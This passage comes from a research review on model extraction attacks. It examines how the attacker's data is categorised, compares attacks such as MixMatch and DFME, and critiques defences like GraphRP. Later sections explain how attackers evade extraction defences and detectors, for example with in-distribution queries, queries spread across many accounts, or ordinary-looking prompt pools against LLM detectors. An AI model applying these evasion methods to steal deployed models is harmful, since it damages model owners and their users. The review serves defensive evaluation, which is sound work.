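gain = fidelity(a, L, q) − fidelity(a, L, 0)

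The gain can be zero even when fidelity is high. On Cora, for example, the attacker with a shadow graph gained nothing from querying the target.

Fresh samples from 𝒟 are only one choice of test data. Oksuz and colleagues point out that a copied decision tree can agree with the original on ordinary test data and still be wrong on branches that such data never reaches. They prefer to also test on points spread evenly over the input space when the claim is that the whole function was recovered.

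Most of the categories then become choices of a:

| Category | What the attacker receives |
|---|---|
| Original data, narrow sense | m inputs from S |
| Original data, broad sense | m inputs from S, or m new inputs from 𝒟 |
| Problem-domain data | m inputs from another distribution, 𝒟′, for the same task |
| Non-problem-domain data | m inputs from a distribution 𝒟″ that fits neither the task nor 𝒟 |
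| Data-free, strict sense | No real inputs, and no public model that learned from real data |

The definition can also cover an attacker who knows only a published average. If a rival knows that one loaf in twenty burns, the definition can state whether that figure describes Monday's loaves (the training set S) or the bakery's output in general (the distribution 𝒟).

The loose sense of "data-free" has no row because it restricts how the attacker uses data, not what data the attacker has. For MAZE-PD, a is the 100 training images, whether the attacker sends them to the target or uses them only to guide a generator. An owner deciding what to keep secret needs to know a, while a researcher studying generators may care more about how the attacker uses the images. The dispute over "data-free" therefore seems to be partly about whether the term describes an attacker's knowledge or a method.

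### Where the illustration breaks down

The definition is less precise in practice than it looks, because it treats 𝒟, 𝒟′ and 𝒟″ as known. Researchers have only finite collections of data, and many distributions could have produced the same collection. Suppose 50 of Monday's 1,000 loaves are burnt. They could plausibly have come from a bakery that burns 4% of its loaves or one that burns 6%. A CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 pixel values instead of one burnt-or-good label, so 50,000 pictures leave far more uncertainty about the distribution they came from.

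Researchers can avoid specifying the distribution by splitting one collection at random between the owner and the attacker, which makes both halves equally good samples of the same source. Real attackers can't do this, so they have to judge whether their data comes from the same distribution as the owner's. Even data from the same source might not qualify if the source changed after the owner collected theirs.

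Shafran and colleagues suggest measuring the attacker's knowledge by the probability that a query lands among the in-distribution inputs, which they treat as a useful region within the space of all possible inputs. For random guesses, they estimate this probability at one in ten million for their CIFAR-10 models and one in ten thousand for MNLI. For an attacker who knows the region exactly, the probability is 1.

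This gives a continuous scale instead of four categories, but the numbers depend on where one draws the region's boundary. The scale also ignores how the queries are spread within the region. If an attacker had only CIFAR-10 frog images, every query would fall inside the region, but the attacker would have no examples of the other nine classes.

#### Distances and features

A distance between datasets could replace the judgement about whether 𝒟′ is close to 𝒟. One standard choice is the total variation distance:

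TV(P, Q) = ½ · Σ | P(x) − Q(x) |

Total variation distance runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with nothing in common. Applied directly to two collections that share no picture, it is always ½ · (1 + 1) = 1, so Monday's photos of loaves are as far from Tuesday's as from holiday snapshots.

A more useful distance has to recognise that two different pictures can be alike, and this depends on which features it compares. Suppose each picture of a loaf has a score for brightness and one for how burnt the crust looks:

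| Picture | Brightness | Burnt crust |
|---|---|---|
| Burnt loaf, old lamp | 2 | 9 |
| Burnt loaf, new lamp | 8 | 9 |
| Good loaf, old lamp | 2 | 3 |

If we compare only brightness, the burnt loaf under the old lamp matches the good loaf and is 6 points away from the other burnt loaf. If we compare only the crust, the reverse is true.

In neural networks, too, two images can be much closer in their pixels than in the values that a hidden layer computes from them. A poisoning attack by Suciu and colleagues relies on this difference. For CIFAR-10 they used the third hidden layer, because earlier layers required larger changes to the images and later ones made the attack less likely to work on another network. The distance between two datasets could therefore depend on which layer is used to measure it.

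A definition based on the target's hidden layers would use the same features the target uses. A researcher who trained the target could measure those layers, but a real attacker couldn't. Under this definition, the same photographs could also be problem-domain data for one target and non-problem-domain data for another that does the same task with a different architecture.

#### Similar data and useful data

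Even an agreed distance wouldn't measure how much a dataset helps the attacker. Shafran and colleagues give an example with inputs from 0 to 100, of which only those from 20 to 80 are in-distribution. If the border between the classes is one straight line, y = αx, an attacker can find it with two queries from anywhere. If the line bends once on each side of the in-distribution region, the attacker has to find five parameters, which takes at least six queries. With two further bends on each side, the attacker has to find nine parameters, which takes at least ten.

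All three cases have the same in-distribution region, the same border inside it, and the same distance from any query to that region. Only the target's behaviour outside the region differs, yet outside queries range from being as useful as any others to revealing little about the in-distribution region. No distance calculated from the datasets alone could reflect this difference. Real targets can behave similarly. For example, CIFAR-10's images of animals and vehicles worked better than handwritten digits for copying a classifier of house numbers.

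One could instead define closeness by usefulness, calling 𝒟′ close to 𝒟 if an attack works about as well with either. But then the finding that closer data makes better copies would be true by definition. A dataset's category would also change whenever someone invented a better attack.

#### What public models contain

The list L has a different problem. Recording that an attacker used Stable Diffusion 2.1 is enough for another researcher to download the same version and repeat the experiment. But deciding whether the attack is strictly data-free, or whether the generator's training data overlaps with S, requires knowing what that data was.

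Oliynyk and colleagues describe what a pre-trained generator has learned as a "significant hidden contribution" to an attack. The illustrative definition lists public models separately from a, but this only puts their unknown training data under a different symbol.

### Why no definition has settled

The sources give only partial reasons. Oliynyk and colleagues write that methodology becomes more precise as a field matures, and that research on evasion attacks has clear threat models, which research on model stealing lacks. Shafran and colleagues write that they know of no formal definition of successful model extraction, so even the attack's aim is unsettled.

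Time alone may not make definitions consistent. Researchers have written privacy attacks as games since 2016, but Salem and colleagues still found versions of membership inference whose differences in detail can change their meaning and substantially alter results.

None of these works explains why the attacker's data in particular is so hard to define, so the rest of this paragraph is inference. Training records and fresh samples from the same source are easy to define formally. Data from other sources is harder, because its distance from the training distribution depends on which features are compared, and its usefulness depends on the target model and the attack. Membership inference games avoid this problem by giving the attacker the training distribution 𝒟. A definition of model stealing can't do this, because many papers on the subject are about attackers who lack good data.

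Incentives may also contribute to the inconsistencies. According to Oliynyk and colleagues, papers tend to assume attackers with little knowledge, and a successful attack by such an attacker is more threatening. A vague category makes it easier to claim that an attack needs little knowledge. No source suggests that anyone exploits this, and most of the inconsistencies probably have more innocent causes.

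### Would ordered categories be enough?

Researchers could perhaps do without a formal definition if they ranked the categories from strong to weak and described their data well. Oliynyk and colleagues recommend much of the necessary reporting. They ask researchers to name the category, check the attacker's data for overlap with the target's, and disclose the data behind any pre-trained or auxiliary model. With those details, a reader can repeat an attack, or run another on the same images, without calculating any distance.

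This argument is good when the aim is to compare attacks on named datasets, but its ranking is a weak point. In the CIFAR-100 distillation experiment, training records gave higher accuracy and fresh samples gave higher fidelity, so the ranking depends on whether the attacker wants accuracy or fidelity.

A more limited ranking would avoid this. One attacker knows at least as much as another if the first could work out everything the second knows. A rival with Monday's and Tuesday's pictures ranks above one with Monday's alone, who ranks above one who knows only how many of Monday's loaves were burnt. The better informed rival can always ignore the extra information, so their best possible attack is never worse. A particular attack can still do worse with the extra information if its method uses that information badly.

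This ranking needs no distance measure, but it leaves many pairs of attackers unranked. A rival with only Monday's pictures and one with only Tuesday's can't be ranked, because each has pictures the other lacks. The same is true of an attacker with problem-domain data and one with non-problem-domain data, unless one collection contains the other.

Describing the test data in full also can't support a claim about a whole category of data. Suppose a hospital buys a defence that the seller says stops attackers with non-problem-domain data. The seller tested it on house numbers and ImageNet photographs, and described both in full. The hospital still can't tell whether the claim covers an attacker who has another hospital's scans of a different organ. To answer that, someone would have to define the category or test the defence on those scans.

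## Comparing attacks under equal knowledge

Anyone who develops a new attack has to choose earlier ones to compare it with, even while the meaning of "original data" is in dispute. In their August 2025 review, Oliynyk and colleagues propose comparing only attacks that assume the same knowledge of three things: data, the target's output and the target's architecture. There are four kinds of data, three kinds of output (labels, probabilities, and explanations or gradients) and two architecture settings (the substitute has the same design as the target, or a different one). This gives

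4 × 3 × 2 = 24 combinations

The reviewers placed each of their 47 papers in every combination it tested. If they couldn't tell whether the architectures matched, they put the paper under both settings. The largest group, 11 papers, combines non-problem-domain data, labels only and different architectures, though two of those papers may not belong there. Six of the 24 combinations are empty, and more than half hold at most three papers. At least five of the six empty combinations are among the eight with explanations.

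### What extra measurements can fix

The 24 combinations leave out the attacker's goal and query budget, because researchers can make studies comparable on both by reporting more results. If one team reports accuracy and another reports fidelity, each can measure the missing score on the models it already has, as long as both use the same test images. A team can also report results at several numbers of queries, not just the maximum. *SoK*, the 2026 review of explanation-based attacks, recommends plotting fidelity against queries, since a final score doesn't show whether the attack needed its whole budget.

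Transferability is harder to compare across papers. Twelve of the papers report how much they allowed an adversarial example to differ from the original image, and the limits range from 0.01 to 0.90. Larger changes generally make it easier to fool the target, so scores measured under different limits aren't comparable. But two teams could still agree on a limit and retest their existing models.

Changing what the attacker knows can change the attack itself. DFME, for example, can't work as designed if the service returns only labels. The reviewers similarly argue that an attack designed to need no real data loses its purpose if the attacker gets some.

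### Two results for CIFAR-10

The table compares DFME with the MixMatch attack by Jagielski and colleagues, in which the attacker has photographs but obtains only a few labels.

| | MixMatch | DFME |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker's real images | All 50,000 training images, unlabelled | None |
| Category | Original data | Data-free |
| Queries | 4,000 | 20 million |
| Target's accuracy | 95.75% | 95.5% |
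| Substitute's accuracy | 93.3% | 88.1% |

MixMatch produced a copy that was 5 points more accurate than DFME's, with one five-thousandth of the queries. But a hospital that keeps its scans secret has little reason to fear this version of MixMatch, because outsiders don't have the images the attack needs. DFME may be a threat to the hospital if the service allows millions of queries. An attacker who has the training images has no reason to use DFME, since sending CIFAR-10 images to the same target gave a substitute with 95.2% accuracy. The 5-point gap may therefore reflect the data the attackers had rather than the quality of their methods.

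Accuracy can mislead even without this problem. On SVHN, a dataset of house numbers, MixMatch's copy reached 95.82% with 250 queries and DFME's reached 95.2% with 2 million. MixMatch's copy scored higher but was 1.5 points less accurate than its target, while DFME's was only 1.0 point less accurate than its own target. The review therefore recommends reporting the target's accuracy too.

*Model Extraction Attacks Revisited* (2023) comes closer to a fair test. It compares the fidelity achieved by MixMatch and by ordinary training on CIFAR-10 at equal numbers of queries.

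| Queries | Ordinary training | MixMatch |
|---|---|---|
| 256 | 35.1% | 49.4% |
| 1,024 | 49.5% | 79.2% |
| 4,096 | 73.9% | 83.2% |

MixMatch also received one unlabelled image for every labelled one, so it had twice as many images. The comparison is fair if the attacker has plenty of images and few queries, but not if the attacker is short of images.

The number of unlabelled images probably matters a great deal. With 250 queries and the rest of the training set unlabelled, Jagielski and colleagues got a substitute with 87.98% accuracy. With 256 queries and 256 unlabelled images, the 2023 experiment reached only 49.4% fidelity. The measures and targets differ, but that seems unlikely to explain a gap of nearly 40 points. Shafran and colleagues argue that attack performance is misinterpreted in current evaluations. A reader could easily misinterpret these two results if they saw only the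 description both attacks would share, "MixMatch, CIFAR-10, about 250 queries".

Results can also differ by chance when attackers have equal knowledge. The 2023 experiment includes three comparisons with ordinary training at 512 queries, in which ordinary training reached 50.4%, 47.9% and 33.9% fidelity. In the third, two methods that use adversarial examples improved on ordinary training by only 2 to 3 points, which is too small a difference to mean much without repeated runs.

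### The review's checklist, filled in

Oliynyk and colleagues intend their reporting recommendations for all kinds of models, not only image classifiers. The recommendations cover the attacker's data and its overlap with the target's data, as well as pre-training, the target's output, the architectures and the query budget.

The table applies the checklist to an attack on models that classify whole graphs, such as molecules. *Defending against Model Extraction for GNNs with Model Reprogramming* (Wen, Wang and Huang, 2026) uses this attack to test a defence called GraphRP. The attack chooses its queries using the method from Knockoff Nets.

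| Item | What the paper reports |
|---|---|
| Kind of data | From outside the training distribution; **not stated** whether it is problem-domain data |
| Name of the attacker's dataset | **Not stated** |
| Overlap with the target's data | Assumes no identical graphs; **no measurement** |
| Data for auxiliary models | **Not stated** for the generator used in one further test |
| Pre-training of the target | "Pre-trained", apparently meaning trained on the private data before the defence was added; **not stated** whether it started from scratch |
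| Pre-training of the substitute | **Not stated** |
| Target's output | Probabilities in some tests, labels in others |
| Architectures | Different in the main tests |
| Query budget | 10 times the size of the training set with probabilities, 20 times with labels |
| Validation set | **Not stated** |

Wen and colleagues published their code, which may fill some of these gaps. The most important gap is the missing dataset name. In one test on MUTAG, a collection of molecules, the undefended target was 94.5% accurate and the copy was 76.5% accurate, but a reader can't tell from the paper whether the attacker had similar molecules or quite different graphs.

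### Defences that expect unfamiliar queries

GraphRP depends on the attacker's data being different from the owner's. For each query, it calculates structural features of the graph, such as how densely its nodes are connected. It then measures the distance d to the nearest of several typical patterns in the owner's training data. A gate decides how strongly to distort the answer:

α = 1/(1 + e^(−10·(d − τ)))

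The threshold τ starts at a distance that 95% of the owner's graphs fall below. If d is 0.3 below the threshold, α is about 0.05 and the target answers almost normally. If d is 0.3 above it, α is about 0.95 and the distortion is close to full strength. Honest customers therefore get less distorted answers, but so does an attacker whose graphs resemble theirs.

The paper's theoretical guarantee has the same limit. Under several assumptions, Wen and colleagues prove that

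Q ≥ E[ ½ · α² · δᵀ I δ ] − 2M · TV

Q is the copy's loss (a measure of error) on ordinary graphs minus the target's loss on the same graphs. δ is the distortion, I measures how strongly the target's output reacts to it, and M is the largest possible loss. TV is the total variation distance between the training distribution and the attacker's distribution. If the attacker has fresh samples from the training distribution, TV is zero and α is usually close to zero, so the formula guarantees almost no protection.

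It also guarantees little against very unfamiliar queries. The first term approximates part of a loss that can't exceed M, while the second term reaches 2M when the two distributions don't overlap. The case for GraphRP therefore depends on its experiments.

In the MUTAG test, the GraphRP defence cut the copy's accuracy from 76.5% to 60.3% and the target's own accuracy by only about 1 point. Wen and colleagues also tested an attacker who had some of the private data. Adding 10% of that data to the queries raised the copy's accuracy to 63.6% with GraphRP and 81.7% without it. This is evidence that a small leak doesn't defeat the defence. But if the 10% refers to the training set, the leaked graphs made up only about 1% of the queries, because the query budget was ten times the size of that set.

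Wen and colleagues did not test an attacker whose queries all came from the training distribution. Judging by how the gate works, such an attacker would get nearly normal answers and a copy about as good as one made without the defence. When introducing the subject, they define data-based attacks as those in which the attacker's dataset is distributed similarly to the training data, but their threat model assumes that every attacker's data comes from outside the training distribution.

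In a further test, a generator trained to imitate the structure of the owner's graphs raised the copy's accuracy only from 60.3% to 61.5%. An attacker with fresh samples doesn't need this imitation, which Wen and colleagues argue is hard without the private training set.

*MISLEADER* (2025) reports that most existing defences make the same assumption, and proposes one that does not, using an ensemble of distilled models. *ADS-C* (2026) describes detectors that rely on the assumption as futile against attackers with in-distribution data, and adds that attackers can also evade detectors by spreading their queries over many accounts.

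Language models have a similar problem. In their October 2026 benchmark, Liu and colleagues tested two detectors, MMD and SEAT, against different ways of choosing prompts. They detected an attack that generates prompts from templates and asks follow-up questions, but the detectors largely failed to distinguish normal traffic from prompts drawn from a fixed pool of ordinary questions.

The reviewers consider attacks with strong knowledge more useful for testing defences, because they show the worst case. An owner who wants to know how well a defence works should therefore ask for a separate result against an attacker with fresh samples. For GraphRP, this would only require holding out some private graphs before training the target and using them as queries.

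### Objections to the 24 combinations

Because so many combinations are nearly empty, a new attack may have no comparable published attack. This makes it harder to reuse figures from earlier papers, but researchers can still run an earlier attack under the new conditions if its code is available. They can also remove one part of their own attack and measure the difference. *SoK* gives the example of DTMEA, which trains the substitute on explanations as well as predictions. Adding explanations to the same design raised accuracy by 1.25 points on MNIST and 9.25 points on CIFAR-10.

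The rule also excludes some informative comparisons. If an attack that requires less knowledge scores higher against the same target with the same budget, it is the better attack for both attackers, because the better-informed one can use it too. In the CIFAR-10 example, the attacker with more knowledge got the better copy, so this argument doesn't show which attack is better.

In other respects the combinations are too broad, most obviously because they don't account for whether the attacker uses a pre-trained model. Two attacks in *Attackers Can Do Better* share a combination (data-free, labels only, different architectures), but the pre-trained substitute was about 31 points more accurate than the one trained from scratch.

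Oliynyk and colleagues acknowledge that they left out pre-training and explain that most papers don't give the necessary information. Only seven of the 47 state whether the target was pre-trained. Adding a yes-or-no question about pre-training for each model would turn 24 combinations into 96, and the reviewers couldn't have assigned most of the papers to one. Reporting pre-training separately, as they recommend, seems more practical for now.

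The disputed borders between the four kinds of data cause a similar problem. The reviewers' definition of "data-free" covers both versions of the attack by Sanyal and colleagues, one using photographs and the other using drawn shapes, even though their results on CIFAR-100 differ by 29 points. Fewer categories would make this worse. *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* divides such attacks only into data-based and data-free, which would put an attacker with the training records in the same class as one with unrelated photographs.

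Attacks in the same combination can also differ in ways unrelated to knowledge. The 47 papers use more than 20 datasets for their targets, and six papers leave out at least some information about the target model. The reviewers therefore recommend attacking the same target as the earlier work, or training a new one to about the same accuracy.

*SoK* takes a more cautious approach and does not rank extraction methods across papers. Many of the comparisons it reviews change several things at once, including the precision of the predictions, the auxiliary data, the substitute's architecture and how the attacker chooses queries.
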